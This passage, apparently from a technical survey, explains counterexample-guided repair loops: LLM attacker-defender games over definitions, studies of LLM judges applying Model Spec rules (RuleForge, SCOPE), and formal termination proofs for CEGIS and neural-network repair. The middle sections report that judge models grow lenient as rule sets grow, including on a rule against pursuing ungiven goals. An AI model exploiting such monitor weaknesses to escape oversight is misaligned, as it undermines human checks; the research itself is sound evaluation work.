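In the longest runs, three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and the share of counterexamples that the judge considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. The judge's ratings of accuracy rose only slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed flat, which suggests that the share did not fall mainly because the definitions had fewer faults. These ratings come from the same lenient model that judged the counterexamples. Nobody ran the game with human players, so the result does not show whether people would have done better.

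The set-up partly explains the decline. The attacker had to write a scenario in every round, even when it found nothing wrong, whereas Jha and Seshia's counterexample query allows a blank answer. By the end, about nine in ten repairs responded to cases that even this judge rejected. The repairs often just added exceptions, although the instructions prohibited this.

Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs did not help. When Opus wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs, 35% of its counterexamples were valid with the history and 36% without it. The models also repeatedly added and removed some conditions. For example, the requirement to understand principles appeared in or disappeared from the definition of "expert" about four times in each ten-round run.

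### One rule among fifty-seven

A language model can also apply a rule differently depending on which other rules it is given. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 57 short rules based on OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule about regulated advice, it found that the melatonin answer broke that rule. When it was given all 57 rules, it found that the answer broke none of them.

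Liao and colleagues asked six judge models about 500 scenarios, each consisting of a user's message and a chatbot's answer. They counted "no" as 0, "unsure" as ½ and "yes" as 1. A judge is inconsistent on scenario s if

Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s), taken over all rules c in C

where Y_C(s) is its verdict on the whole rule set C, and Y_c(s) is its verdict when it sees rule c separately. One clear violation of any rule should therefore make the overall verdict "yes". With two rules, the judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of the scenarios. With all 57, they were inconsistent on 40–80%.

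The judges could combine verdicts correctly. When they had to list a verdict for every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list. But they read the individual rules differently in the two settings. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates, and nearly all the judges' shifts were towards leniency. Random variation between repeated runs stayed low as the rule set grew, so it cannot explain the trend.

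An inconsistency between verdicts does not show which one is wrong. The list includes "Be warm", "Be curious" and "Be creative". A judge shown only one of these rules may well find that a plain factual answer breaks it, and one such "yes" among 57 is enough to fail the answer. A judge shown the whole list may sensibly conclude that creativity matters little for such an answer. Leniency is more worrying for strict rules. All six judges were less likely to find a violation of "No other objectives", which forbids a model to pursue goals it was not given, when they saw it with the other rules.

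The original Model Spec ranks its rules by authority. Including the ranking made three of the judges more consistent and two less so. Training reduced the inconsistency of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, from 70.9% to 37.5% on new scenarios. A judge trained this way learns to agree with its own rule-by-rule verdicts, including any that are too strict.

### RuleForge: editing rules until readers agree

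Liao and colleagues also tried revising the rules without changing the judge. Their system, RuleForge, has an attacker, the scenario generator, and a defender, the rule amender. The generator looks for scenarios on which reasonable readers of the rules disagree. The amender rewrites rules or adds "meta-rules" that define terms or set priorities.

A panel of judges measures the disagreement. The panel is a single model, Gemma, prompted with twelve different strategies for interpreting rules. The ambiguity of rule set C on scenario s, written Amb_C(s), is the entropy of the panel's verdicts:

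Amb_C(s) = −Σ p log p

where the p are the shares of "yes", "no" and "unsure". In bits, the entropy is 0 if all twelve judges agree, 0.41 if they split eleven to one, and 1 if half choose "yes" and half "no".

A counterexample in this loop shows that a rule is unclear, and not that it gives the wrong answer. The amender could remove all ambiguity by declaring that every answer breaks the rules. RuleForge therefore adds a penalty Ω(C) for departing from the original intent, and looks for the rule set that minimizes

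max Amb_C(s) + λΩ(C), with the maximum taken over all scenarios s

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. No program can search all scenarios, so the amender's actual reward for a draft C′ uses the average over the set S collected so far:

R(C′) = 1 − average of Amb_C′(s) over S − λΩ(C′)

An average can improve while one scenario remains as ambiguous as before. The generator compensates to some extent by adding only the most ambiguous scenarios it finds. The loop runs as follows:

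1. The generator writes scenarios and keeps those with high ambiguity.
2. If 1 minus the average ambiguity on S exceeds a threshold θ, the rules have become clear enough on the old scenarios, and the generator adds harder ones.
3. The amender writes several drafts, and the one with the highest reward becomes the new rule set.
4. The amender records the result and uses it to guide the next drafts.

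The pseudocode ends the loop after a set number of episodes, or earlier if "a stopping rule fires", but does not define that rule. It also does not compare the best draft with the current rule set, so a round can lower the reward.

To calculate the penalty, a language model compares each revised rule with the original and scores the revision from 0 (a reasonable clarification) to 4 (an absurd change). Comparing with the original rather than the previous draft prevents many small, individually harmless edits from gradually changing what the rules require.

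Liao and colleagues ran RuleForge ten times, kept the two rule sets with the highest final reward, and tested both with Gemma on 500 scenarios not used in the revision. Gemma's verdicts went from inconsistent to consistent on 17.8% of the 500 scenarios with one rule set and 21.4% with the other, and from consistent to inconsistent on 4.0% with each. The net improvement is about 14 and 17 percentage points. With the original rules, Gemma was inconsistent on 66% to 72% of the scenarios, depending on the prompt, so with the new rules it probably remained inconsistent on about half of the 500 scenarios or more.

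Both rule sets received an intent penalty of zero, yet they differ on what is probably the most important question:

| | Revised rule set 1 | Revised rule set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What wins in a conflict | The user's explicit instructions, then the safety and legal rules | The safety and legal rules |
| "Do not lie" becomes | A ban on incorrect information, except in fiction | A ban on information the agent knows to be false |

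If a user explicitly asks for dangerous information, the two rule sets give opposite results. An honest mistake breaks the rewritten rule on lying in the first set but not in the second. Liao and colleagues consider both sets valid readings of the original rules, which were unranked, and leave the choice to whoever is responsible for the rules. The penalty can't be used to choose between the sets, because its instructions assign a score of zero to any meta-rule that sets up a "reasonable hierarchy". The designers could choose by ruling on a single case in which a user's instruction conflicts with a safety rule, just as the security officer ruled on a case in the earlier access example.

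Because Gemma was the generator, the amender and the whole panel, RuleForge can also miss faults that Gemma does not detect. If all twelve readings of a rule are wrong in the same way, the ambiguity is zero and there is no signal for the amender to change it. Liao and colleagues warn against using the system without human supervision.

### SCOPE: compiling a policy into small questions

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) keeps the written policy fixed as the specification, and its defender revises a program that applies the policy. The program can contain predicates, which are narrow questions for a small language model, and extractors, which are ordinary functions that extract or count things. Python code combines the answers into a verdict.

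One test policy requires a customer-support agent to escalate a conversation when the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A program could use an extractor to list the customer's messages, use a small model to check whether two messages make the same request, and count the repetitions in code. The model then doesn't have to count or apply the whole policy.

The search begins with the entire policy as a single question. After each run, an analyser traces every wrong verdict to the question or code that caused it and recommends a change. Each change must be based on a clause in the policy, not just on a phrase from one of the samples.

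A fixed set of samples might contain few cases that test a particular exception, so the program could ignore the exception at little cost. Two adversaries therefore read the policy and the current program and write samples on which the two are likely to disagree:

- The *local adversary* examines one question at a time and looks for places where its wording differs from the clause it represents. It adds at most one sample per question in each round.
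- The *systemic adversary* reads the whole program and looks for missing clauses or exceptions that the code combines wrongly. It adds at most three samples per round.

Each adversary gives its sample an intended label and a justification. A teacher model then applies the full policy to the sample without seeing the label or justification. The sample joins the training set only if the teacher's label matches the intended one.

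The value of this filter depends on how independent the two readings are. Suppose the adversary and the teacher each mislabel 10% of samples on a yes-or-no policy. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of samples and both are wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of the samples that pass have the wrong label. If they always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%. SCOPE uses Claude Opus 4.8 for both, so the true figure is probably in between.

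The filter also discards samples on which the policy itself is unclear. RuleForge looks for these cases because they show which rules need rewriting. SCOPE does not rewrite the policy, so such a sample would give its program an unreliable target.

The search stops when the program scores 98% on the current training set, or after eight rounds. It then returns the program that did best on the original, human-labelled samples. Mazza and Levi tested the method on four tasks, with GPT-5.4 nano as the small model. The table gives accuracy on human-labelled samples kept out of the search. For the dashboard task, it gives the average overlap between the predicted and correct sets of items.

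| Task | Whole policy in one prompt | SCOPE without adversaries | SCOPE with adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a critic of coaching messages | 0.60 | 0.783 | 0.839 |
| Escalating support conversations | 0.56 | 0.816 | 0.815 |
| Checking an agent's research plan | 0.59 | 0.813 | 0.865 |
| Finding the dashboard items a user means | 0.38 | 0.744 | 0.782 |

Most of the improvement came from optimizing the program on the original samples. The adversaries added four to six percentage points on three tasks and nothing on escalation. Mazza and Levi report all three gains as significant, using a one-sided test on five runs of each version. After a standard correction for testing four tasks at once, only the gain on research plans remains significant.

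The comparison removes the adversaries altogether, so it does not show how much the agreement filter contributes. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on how the teacher reads the policy, and that nobody yet knows how to verify such programs formally.

### Evidence from outside the loop

A language model that writes the cases, judges them and approves the repairs can approve its own mistakes. The three experiments differ in how much they take from elsewhere:

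| | Counterexample Game | RuleForge | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | People rated 60 cases afterwards | None; Gemma gives all the panel's verdicts | People labelled the original samples; a blind teacher labels new ones |
| Fixed statement of intent | The name of the concept | The original rules, through the penalty | The written policy |
| Held-out cases | None | 500 scenarios, judged by Gemma | A test set labelled by people |

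Human labels are the strongest reason to trust these results. They showed how lenient the judge in the Counterexample Game was, and that SCOPE's adversaries did more than bring the program closer to the teacher's own reading. RuleForge's held-out scenarios show only that Gemma became more consistent on new cases, because nobody compared its verdicts with those of the people affected by the rules.

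Held-out cases can miss faults even when every label is certain. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote regular expressions for 30 tasks and repaired them in response to counterexamples. No judge was involved, because a computer can determine exactly whether a string matches a regular expression. The average pass rate on 24 hidden checks per task rose from 71% to 100%. Further probing then found no failures in 77% of the tasks, but the expressions for the other seven tasks were wrong despite having passed every hidden check.

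## When the loop is guaranteed to end

Loops built on language models usually stop when a score is high enough or they run out of rounds. If the attacker is a verifier, and the defender stores every counterexample and finds a fitting candidate whenever one exists, one can often prove that the loop ends even without these stopping rules. Such proofs concern the number of rounds. Jha and Seshia treat this separately from the work the defender and attacker do in each round, since a loop of ten rounds can still take years if each search is hard enough.

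### Finitely many candidates or cases

Suppose the candidate space contains N candidates. Each counterexample refutes at least the current candidate, which the defender cannot propose again because it fails on a stored case. If one of the candidates is correct, the attacker can return at most N − 1 counterexamples. If none is correct, the defender runs out of candidates after at most N counterexamples, and the loop reports failure.

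The loop is also guaranteed to end if the number of possible cases is finite, even if there are infinitely many candidates. Each proposal already meets the specification on all the stored cases, so any counterexample the attacker returns must be a new case. In the access example, the 27 blocking rules decide on only eight possible requests, so no run can produce more than eight counterexamples.

These bounds prove that the loop ends, but they are usually far too high to predict when it will end. The sketch of the AES cipher had 2³²⁷⁶⁸ candidates and 2²⁵⁶ inputs, but the loop finished in 655 rounds.

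### Halving the candidates

Dana Angluin studied learners that can make *equivalence queries*, which are correctness queries with a single right answer. In 1988 Nick Littlestone analysed a strategy for this setting, now called the halving algorithm. The defender decides each case by majority vote among the candidates that still fit. Each counterexample the attacker finds eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, because at least half of them voted for the wrong decision. With N candidates at the start, the attacker can return at most log₂ N counterexamples.

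With 27 candidates, halving needs at most four counterexamples, which leave at most 13, 6, 3 and then 1 candidate. The gain is larger for the function that has to change its value at 334,455, because plain CEGIS could try every lower threshold first. If the threshold can be any 32-bit number, halving needs at most 32 counterexamples, because the majority vote among thresholds is the middle threshold.

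However, a majority vote of the candidate rules is not always one of the candidates. Only eight of the 27 rules block any given request, so the first majority vote blocks nothing. But every rule blocks at least one request, so none of them matches that vote. The defender then needs a verifier that also checks proposals from outside the candidate space.

The advantage of proposing the majority vote can disappear if the defender may propose only rule sets that are themselves candidates. Suppose there are a million candidates, each flagging a different one of a million requests. If the defender proposes the candidate that flags request 5, the attacker can reply that request 5 is harmless, which removes only that candidate. The defender may therefore need 999,999 counterexamples. The majority vote is not a candidate, because it flags nothing. If the defender could propose it, the only possible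 counterexample would be the request that should be flagged, which would identify the correct candidate and end the search.

Halving also requires the defender to count the remaining candidates, which is usually much harder than finding one of them. A SAT solver returns whichever fitting candidate it finds first, so the logarithmic bound does not apply to ordinary CEGIS.

L* avoids this counting because it can also query individual cases. It learns an automaton by finding strings that lead to different states, meaning that some continuation is accepted after one string and rejected after the other. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so if the smallest correct automaton has n states, the attacker can return at most n − 1 counterexamples. The number of queries about individual strings is polynomial in the alphabet size, the length of the longest counterexample and n, so needlessly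 long counterexamples make more work for the learner.

### The shortest possible list of cases

Formally, the teaching dimension of a candidate space C is

TD(C) = max over c in C of (min |T|)

where T ranges over the lists of correctly decided cases that only c fits. For the 27 blocking rules it is four. Take the rule "guest and confidential". Four wrong rules are so similar to it that each needs a separate case:

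| Case | Decision | Wrong rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Guest, confidential, day | block | guest and confidential and night |
| Guest, confidential, night | block | guest and confidential and day |
| Guest, public, day | allow | guest |
| Staff, confidential, day | allow | confidential |

These four cases also exclude all the other rules, and none of the 27 needs a longer list. In general, the teaching dimension is at most one less than the number of candidates, because one case is always enough to rule out each wrong candidate.

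The lower bound that Jha and Seshia derive from this number holds if the cases alone must rule out every alternative. The loop can end sooner if the verifier approves a proposal. For example, a halving defender who breaks ties in favour of "allow" first proposes to block nothing. The attacker may return the guest's daytime request for confidential data and then the same request at night. The defender then proposes "guest and confidential", and the verifier accepts it after these two counterexamples, although "guest", "confidential" and "always" also fit both cases.

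Jha and Seshia also prove that finding the smallest number of queries is NP-hard. They show that any method for this would also solve the set cover problem, which is to cover a collection of elements with as few of the given sets as possible. Here the elements are wrong candidates, and each case is the set of candidates that it refutes. Picking the case that refutes the most remaining candidates each time can take more cases than necessary. Suppose case A refutes candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4, case B refutes 1, 3 and 5, and case C refutes 2, 4 and 6. Starting with A requires all three cases, but B and C are enough. A loop does not have to solve this problem if a longer run is acceptable.

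### Infinitely many candidates

Even with infinitely many candidates, the loop is guaranteed to end if at least one is correct and the defender can put them in a list and always propose the first that fits the stored cases. If the first correct candidate is in position m, the defender reaches it after at most m − 1 counterexamples, because each counterexample removes at least one candidate ahead of it. A defender that tries expressions from smallest to largest will therefore find a correct one if the grammar contains any. If the grammar contains none, the loop may run forever.

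Jha and Seshia analyse a harder situation, in which the attacker objects only to candidates that allow too much. They number the possible behaviours of a program, and the target is the set of behaviours that the specification allows. The attacker does not object to a candidate that allows too little, so the defender also receives a stream of examples in which every allowed behaviour eventually appears. The aim is *learning in the limit*, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. After some finite number of rounds, the candidate must be correct and never change again. The defender need not know when this has happened, so learning in the limit is weaker than termination.

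Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, use an example from language learning to show what counterexamples add. Suppose the target forbids exactly one behaviour. A defender who sees only allowed behaviours can always propose to forbid the lowest-numbered behaviour that has not yet appeared, and will eventually be right. If the target may also forbid nothing, no method based on allowed behaviours alone is certain to succeed, because any finite list of them fits both a target that forbids nothing and one that forbids a behaviour not on the list. With counterexamples, the defender can solve this by proposing to allow everything, since the attacker then returns the forbidden behaviour if there is one.

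The attacker's choice of counterexample may matter too. The table compares three restricted attackers with one that can return any counterexample. "Weaker" means that the defender can no longer learn some families of targets. A defender with finite memory can keep the current candidate and a limited amount of other information, but not a growing list of cases.

| Counterexamples returned | Where this occurs | Unlimited memory | Finite memory |
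|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest one | Tools that look for the simplest failure | Equally strong | Equally strong |
| Only those below a fixed size | Model checking up to a fixed length | Weaker | Weaker |
| Only those smaller than the largest allowed example so far | Tests made by altering correct runs | Weaker | Neither weaker nor stronger |

Receiving the smallest counterexample instead of an arbitrary one can save the defender rounds, but it does not make any new targets learnable. Suppose the target is a square with corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the defender starts by accepting every point with whole-number coordinates. The counterexamples closest to the centre, (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), locate all four sides, while an arbitrary counterexample such as (0, 1000) gives much less information about the top side. But even if the attacker returns arbitrary counterexamples, the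 defender can find the smallest one by proposing sets that contain a single point and working outwards until the attacker objects. This takes more rounds but very little memory.

A fixed size limit does harm when the only forbidden behaviour exceeds it, because the attacker never returns that behaviour and the defender has to rely on allowed examples alone.

A limit on counterexample size that grows with the allowed examples can also hide every counterexample. Suppose the target allows either all behaviours up to some number or all behaviours. If there is a highest allowed number, every counterexample is larger than every allowed example, so the attacker never returns one. An unrestricted verifier would distinguish the two cases by returning a counterexample to "allow everything" whenever there is a highest allowed number. Jha and Seshia's proofs for these two kinds of limit use simpler families,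 which a defender could learn from allowed examples alone, but the families described here support the same conclusions.

With finite memory, the growing limit can help as well as harm. Jha and Seshia construct a family in which the target is either an infinite set of powers of two, identifiable by its smallest member, or a finite set that also contains some number of the form 3 × 2ᵏ. While only powers of two arrive, the defender has to settle on an infinite set and cannot store every number it has seen. If 24 then arrives, the target must be finite, and the defender needs the earlier numbers it did not store.

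A defender facing the restricted attacker can recover these finite sets. It proposes a set containing one number that is certainly forbidden, and the attacker objects only if a larger allowed number has already appeared. By trying different forbidden numbers, the defender learns how large the examples have been, and can then test the possible members up to that size one at a time. An unrestricted attacker objects to every forbidden number, so its replies give no information about which examples have appeared. Jha and Seshia conclude that neither attacker is stronger than the other. Their conclusion depends on a strict memory limit, because a defender with an ever-growing counter could keep testing numbers against the unrestricted attacker until it found the whole finite set.

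### Worst cases at the corners

Neither counting argument works when the candidate has real-valued parameters and the inputs are real numbers too. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study this situation. The defender looks for parameters θ that

minimize J(θ), subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every allowed input x

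where J measures the cost of a repair, such as lost accuracy, and g is negative when the model violates the specification. In each round, the defender minimizes J subject to the constraints for the stored inputs only. The verifier then returns the input with the largest violation.

In one example, the defender must find the value of θ closest to zero that is at least as large as every x between 0 and 1. The defender first proposes 0. The attacker returns the largest violation, which is at x = 1, so the defender raises θ to 1 and the loop ends. The same loop can run forever if the attacker may return any violation.

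The first termination theorem requires g to be linear in x and the allowed inputs to form a polytope, which is a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. A linear function on such a region reaches its lowest value at a corner, so the verifier's worst case is a corner. The defender's later proposals must satisfy the constraint there, so each corner can be a counterexample only once and the loop must end. A box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners, so at most four counterexamples are possible with two inputs and about a million with 20. The theorem covers linear regression and linear support vector machines, which classify inputs by a weighted sum. It also covers networks with many layers if every layer is linear, because g doesn't have to be linear in θ.

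The second theorem applies to a box of inputs and a continuous function g that is monotone in each input, meaning that g either never falls or never rises as that input increases and the others stay fixed. Starting from any worst case, one can move each input in turn to a side of the box, in the direction in which g does not rise, and reach a corner that is just as bad. The loop then ends for the same reason as before, provided that the verifier returns a corner whenever several inputs are equally bad. A single artificial neuron is monotone in each input because it computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a function that never falls.

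Whenever the loop ends, the result is optimal. The final θ is the best choice under the stored constraints, and it also satisfies all the others. Adding constraints can only remove options, so no θ that satisfies every constraint is better. If the defender finds only a local minimum in each round, the result is also a local minimum.

The corners can make the loop unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues repaired linear models that predict where a record is stored in a database. Each model has one input, so each requirement has only two corners, and a standard optimization program can handle all the constraints at once. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met the specification afterwards, compared with 58% and 30% for two counterexample-guided tools. The program finds a repair whenever one exists, so the other 28% presumably had none.

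### Neural networks

When a network combines several neurons, its output can rise and then fall as one input increases. The worst case may therefore lie anywhere in the box, and it can move whenever the parameters change. Boetius and colleagues could not determine whether the loop always ends for neural networks with bounded inputs, even when the verifier returns the worst case.

No proof either way appears to have followed. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop is not guaranteed to end in general. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) describes a related method for networks with up to about 180,000 parameters. It gives no guarantee of convergence either, because the problem is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a point that is only locally best.

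A guarantee is available if the loop may stop when the remaining violation is small. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes such a loop, which Mutapcic and Boyd proposed in 2009. It ends when no violation exceeds a tolerance ε. To see why this can limit the number of rounds, suppose that moving the candidate by a distance s changes g by at most L × s. Each rejected candidate violated its counterexample by more than ε, and every later candidate satisfies the constraint there, so the two are more than ε/L apart. A ball of radius R in r dimensions has room for at most

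(1 + 2RL/ε)ʳ

points with this spacing. If RL/ε is 10, that is 441 candidates for two parameters, but about 17 trillion for ten.

This argument also covers ordinary neural networks if inputs and parameters stay within fixed limits and the defender can always find parameters that fit the stored cases. However, the bound is useless for networks with thousands of parameters, and no practical method is certain to find parameters that fit. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) applies Mutapcic and Boyd's result to a problem with a much smaller candidate. The defender looks for a changed input that a network would classify differently from the original, and the attacker looks for a slightly altered network that would still give the changed input its original class.

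Some of these proofs require a positive tolerance. In *Minimal-time nonlinear control via semi-infinite programming* (2023), the loop ends after finitely many rounds if the tolerance is positive, but with a tolerance of zero it may keep approaching a solution without ending. A defender who cannot accept a small violation can demand a safety margin of ε, so that a candidate that misses this stricter requirement by at most ε still meets the original one.

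Another way to obtain a guarantee is to make the candidate space finite. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, do this for controllers that divide the possible states of a machine into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. Their verifier calculates which states the machine might reach. If one of these is unsafe, the repair program works backwards:

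1. It looks for another action in the last cell before the unsafe state.
2. If every action comes too late, as when a car is already too close to brake, it goes back one step and looks for actions that keep the machine safe for one step longer.
3. It adds the actions that would work to a list of requirements, and a solver looks for one controller that satisfies the whole list.

With finitely many cells, actions and time steps, the program ends with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown". "Unknown" does not prove that no safe controller exists, because the verifier overestimates what the machine can reach.

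In one driving task, 1,000 simulated runs of the original controller showed no unsafe behavior, but the verifier could not certify it. The program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the verifier certified the new controller. Kresse and colleagues note that the danger may have been real but rare, or may have existed only in the verifier's overestimate. They tested the method on systems with few dimensions and consider larger systems the main challenge.

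A defender can also restrict a neural network's parameters to a finite grid, but this is a different problem from repair over continuous parameters. A correct repair may lie between grid points, and rounding it to the grid may break it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) observes that repair tools often search continuously and then round, and recommends stating which of the two problems each tool solves.

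### Cutting through the middle

When every counterexample adds linear constraints on the parameters, the defender can do something similar to halving. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, use this to design controllers that bring a machine to rest at a target state. They look for a function V that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and in every other state some control action makes it fall. The candidates have the form

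V(x) = c₁g₁(x) + … + cᵣgᵣ(x)

where the functions g₁ to gᵣ are fixed and the defender chooses the r coefficients.

If the verifier finds a state in which V fails, a demonstrator, either a human expert or a planning program, supplies a suitable action for that state. The defender then requires V to be positive in that state and to decrease when that action is taken. Both conditions are linear in the coefficients of V, so each cuts the set of remaining candidates along a hyperplane, and the set remains a polytope.

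The cuts always remove the current candidate. If it lies near a corner of the polytope, they may remove little else. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan therefore propose the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. Any flat cut that removes this point takes away at least 1/r of the volume:

Vol(Cⱼ) ≤ (1 − 1/r) Vol(Cⱼ₋₁)

where Cⱼ is the set that remains after j counterexamples. The centre is always a legal candidate because a polytope has no dents or holes, whereas the majority vote among the blocking rules was not.

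Suppose all coefficients start between −Δ and Δ, and the search gives up when the remaining volume is less than that of a box with sides of length 2δ. The number of rounds is then at most

r (log Δ − log δ) / −log(1 − 1/r)

which grows roughly as r². The volume of a polytope is very hard to compute, however. The defender can track the volume of the ellipsoid instead, which shrinks to at most 8/9 of its previous value in each round. This replaces the denominator with −log(8/9), and the bound then grows only in proportion to r. The table shows both bounds when Δ is 100,000 times δ.

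| Coefficients | Bound from the polytope | Bound from the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 196 |
| 10 | 1,093 | 978 |
| 50 | 28,494 | 4,888 |

*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) also mentions using the centre of gravity as the candidate, which removes at least 36% of the volume in each round, however many coefficients there are. This would lower the bound for ten coefficients to about 260 rounds, but the centre of gravity is hard to compute.

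If the search fails under the ellipsoid rule, this proves that no candidate would still satisfy the demonstrator's constraints under every change of up to δ in its coefficients. A suitable function may still exist, for instance one that works with actions the demonstrator did not choose. A poor demonstrator can therefore make the search fail, but it cannot make the search return a wrong function, because the verifier checks V without relying on the demonstrator's actions.

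## How repeated patching fails

The proofs that the loop ends depend on conditions such as a finite candidate space or an attacker that always returns the worst case. Without these conditions, the loop can run forever even when a correct candidate exists. It can also stop at a wrong candidate because the attacker missed a fault, a patch introduced one, or the specification itself was wrong.

### Corrections that keep getting smaller

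In the previous section's example, θ has to be at least as large as every x between 0 and 1, and the worst case leads the defender straight to θ = 1. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop may never end with other counterexamples. Suppose that in round n the attacker returns

xₙ = 1/2 − 1/(n + 2)

and the defender makes the smallest repair, which is to set θ to xₙ.

| Round | θ at the start | Counterexample | Its violation | Worst violation, at x = 1 |
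|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 1/20 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 1/30 | 7/10 |
| 1,000 | about 0.499 | about 0.499 | about 0.000001 | about 0.501 |

Every counterexample is real, and every repair is the best one for the stored cases. But θ slowly approaches 1/2 and never gets near 1.

A defender who cannot get the worst-case counterexample can overshoot, for example by setting θ 0.01 above each counterexample. Every repair then raises θ by more than 0.01, so the loop ends after at most 100 counterexamples, and the final θ is at most 0.01 too high.

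To test whether this problem occurs in practice, Boetius and colleagues modified a verifier so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or search for the worst one. They used both versions to repair several kinds of neural network. Some repairs failed because time ran out or because the defender could not fit the counterexamples, but no run took an unusually large number of rounds.

Stopping at the first counterexample was often faster than searching for the worst one. On the two larger kinds of network, using the worst counterexample usually saved rounds, but finding it took so long that the whole repair was slower in most cases. One of these kinds came from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Within three hours per network, the version that stopped early repaired all 34 of these networks, while the version that searched for the worst counterexample repaired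 28. Both versions produced about equally accurate networks. Boetius and colleagues leave open why the loop ends so reliably without the guarantee.

Searching with a falsifier first, then using the verifier once the falsifier finds nothing more, can save more time. One falsifier, BIM, starts from ten random inputs and changes each one step by step to make the violation worse. In another test, on networks that recognize handwritten digits, starting with BIM was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs, and the early-stopping verifier alone was fastest in 26%. BIM was about ten times as fast as the verifier and could find larger violations, but the verifier often found several counterexamples that BIM had missed.

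### Inputs without a limit

When the inputs are unbounded, even an attacker that always returns the worst case cannot guarantee that the loop ends. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a network that has two parameters. Fixing one of them gives a simpler problem. Writing [z]⁺ for the larger of z and 0, the defender has to

minimize [−θ]⁺, subject to [θ − x]⁺ + [−θ]⁺ ≥ 1 for every real number x.

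The best answer is θ = −1, which makes the second term 1 for every x. However, it has a cost of 1, while any θ ≥ 0 has a cost of 0. The defender therefore prefers θ ≥ 0, where the constraint requires θ to be at least x + 1. If the defender proposes 0, the attacker can return x = 0. The defender then raises θ to 1, the attacker returns x = 1, and so on. Each of these counterexamples is as bad as any other input, since both terms are zero. A large enough θ always satisfies the constraint for the stored counterexamples at zero cost, so the defender never proposes −1 and moves further from it each time.

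In the network with two parameters, the defender can escape by setting the other parameter to exactly 0, but nothing ensures that it will. The defender who earlier answered f(x, y) ≥ x with the constants 0, 1, 2 and so on had the same problem.

Limiting the inputs solves this problem. If x must lie between −10 and 10, the loop ends after at most 11 counterexamples, with θ at 11 or above. The proof then covers only this range. With θ = 11, the input 50 still violates the constraint, so the finished system must reject such inputs or handle them in some other way. One ACAS Xu requirement applies to all aircraft beyond a certain distance, with no upper limit, but the networks accept only a bounded range of inputs, so the verifier has a bounded set to search.

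### No correct candidate

A loop also cannot succeed if no candidate is correct. With finitely many candidates, the defender eventually runs out, but with infinitely many, the defender may find a new one for every counterexample and never discover that the task is impossible.

Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, give a method for proving that no expression in an infinite grammar meets a specification. Their example again asks for the larger of two numbers, but the grammar contains only x, y, 0, 1 and addition. Every expression then has the form ax + by + c, where a, b and c are whole numbers that are not negative. Four inputs rule out all of them:

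- For (0, 0) the result must be 0, so c = 0.
- For (1, 0) it must be 1, so a = 1.
- For (0, 1) it must be 1, so b = 1.
- For (1, 1) it must be 1, but x + y gives 2.

This argument relies on knowing what form the expressions take. Nope, the tool that Hu and colleagues built, works without this knowledge:

1. It turns the grammar into a program that makes arbitrary choices. Each sequence of choices builds one expression and calculates its value on every stored input.
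2. A program analyser called SeaHorn tries to prove that every run of this program gets at least one input wrong. If it succeeds, no candidate is correct.
3. Meanwhile, a synthesizer looks for an expression that fits the stored inputs. If it finds one, an SMT solver checks it on all inputs and either accepts it or returns a new counterexample.

In step 1, the program has to use the same choices for all the inputs. Otherwise, it could answer x for (1, 0) and y for (0, 1), which would fit both inputs without being a single expression. With the four inputs above, SeaHorn proved in half a second that no candidate exists.

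If no candidate fits the stored cases, none meets the full specification. The converse does not hold, because an impossible task can have a fitting candidate for every finite list of cases. For example, a grammar might produce only constants while the specification requires f(x) to be at least x. Every finite list of cases then has a constant that fits it, but no constant works for all whole numbers. The tool Nope would keep adding counterexamples to such a task. Whether a task has a solution is undecidable in general.

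Hu and colleagues tested Nope on 132 impossible tasks, which they made by restricting the grammars of standard problems. It proved 59 of them impossible, in about 16 seconds on average, using between one and nine inputs. None of the existing solvers could prove any of them. The results depended heavily on the restriction:

| What the grammar lacked | Tasks | Proved impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable constants | 45 | 45 |
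| One of the "if" operators a solution needs | 57 | 13 |
| One of the additions a solution needs | 30 | 1 |

Larger grammars produced larger programs and required more inputs, and the running time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) gives a decision procedure for tasks specified by a finite list of examples. The procedure can run alongside CEGIS. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (2024) continues this work with automatic proofs about infinite sets of programs.

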